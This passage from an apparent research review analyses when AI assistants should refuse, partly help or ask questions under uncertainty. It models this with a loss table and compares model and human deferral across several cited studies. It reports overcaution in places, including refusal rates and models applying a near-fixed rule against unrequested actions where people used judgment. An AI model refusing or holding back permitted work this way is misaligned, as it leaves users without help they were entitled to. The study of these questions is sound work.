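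Studies of refusals classify partial help differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models complied fully with 17 percent of requests and partially with 4 percent. But it treats offering an alternative, or even carrying one out, as a feature of a refusal. A polite reminder to Keller in place of the harsh letter could therefore count as partial compliance or as a refusal, depending on the coder. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has separate categories for partial compliance, compliance with a disclaimer and refusal with an alternative. It puts requests for clarification in the same category as off-topic replies, so a sensible question to the user would look like a failure to respond.

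The loss table can include partial help as a fourth action. Suppose a milder letter to Keller has a loss of 2 if the harsh one is permissible, because the user gets less than they could have had, and a loss of 0 if the harsh one is not. If the harsh letter is permissible with probability p, the expected loss is 2p for the milder letter and 4p for refusing, so refusing is worse unless p is zero. The assistant writes the milder letter below 0.5, asks a question between 0.5 and 0.9, and writes the harsh letter above 0.9. Without the milder letter as an option, it would start asking at 0.25.

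This works only if the milder letter is clearly acceptable. If Keller has asked for no contact at all, a polite reminder is also unwelcome. With a loss of 1 when the harsh letter is impermissible, the milder letter has an expected loss of 1 + p, so it is never better than asking first.

### Whether models defer where people disagree

Little of this evidence shows that models defer on the same cases that make people hesitate, and some of it suggests that they defer on different ones. Most studies report only how often a model defers. Suppose people agree about 30 of 40 requests and are split over the other ten. A model that defers on only the ten disputed requests has the same deferral rate as one that defers on only ten of the requests people agree about.

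Kawarada and colleagues compare models with people by the overall shares of complying, deviating and escalating. GPT-4.1 scores 0.99 out of 1 on this measure in the basic advertising and hiring scenarios, but it could have done so while escalating different scenarios than people did. The effect of pressure is more informative. Under pressure, people's answers were more divided and GPT-5 escalated more, as it should if it responds to how difficult a case is. But it may only have responded to signs of improper influence, such as the bonus. Agreement among the crowdworkers was low throughout, at 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. We would expect low agreement if the scenarios are real dilemmas, but it could also reflect different ideas of how much authority an employee has.

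The kidney study compares models with people most directly. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. None of the models had chosen the coin before training. Afterwards they often did, but in more than 60 percent of those cases the person had made a decision, and the models missed more than 75 percent of the cases in which the person had chosen the coin.

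These figures probably understate how well the models perform. Each test case records one person's answer, and another person might have chosen to flip a coin for a different pair of patients. If everyone chose a coin flip in a random fifth of cases, even a model that did so equally often would miss most of the cases where a given person did. A fairer test would have many people judge each pair and check whether the model is undecided more often on pairs where more people are undecided.

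Pochampally's scenarios come closer to that, although only three students judged each one. In 12 pairs of scenarios, the action is the same, but the user asks for it in one scenario and for something narrower in the other, such as a list of calendar conflicts instead of a changed meeting. When the request was narrower, the students' votes for acting fell from 29 of 36 to 19 of 36, nearly an even split, and the models' rates of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. So the models did hold back where people were divided, but they applied a nearly fixed rule against unrequested actions where the students used judgment.

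A model may also predict human hesitation without acting on it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on questions about witnessing a crime. The models predicted that people would report friends and relatives less often than strangers, but their answers about what they would do themselves stayed closer to their judgments of what is right. They could answer only "yes" or "no", so the test cannot show whether they would have deferred. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act, but it has no human results for the same tasks and lists collecting them as future work.
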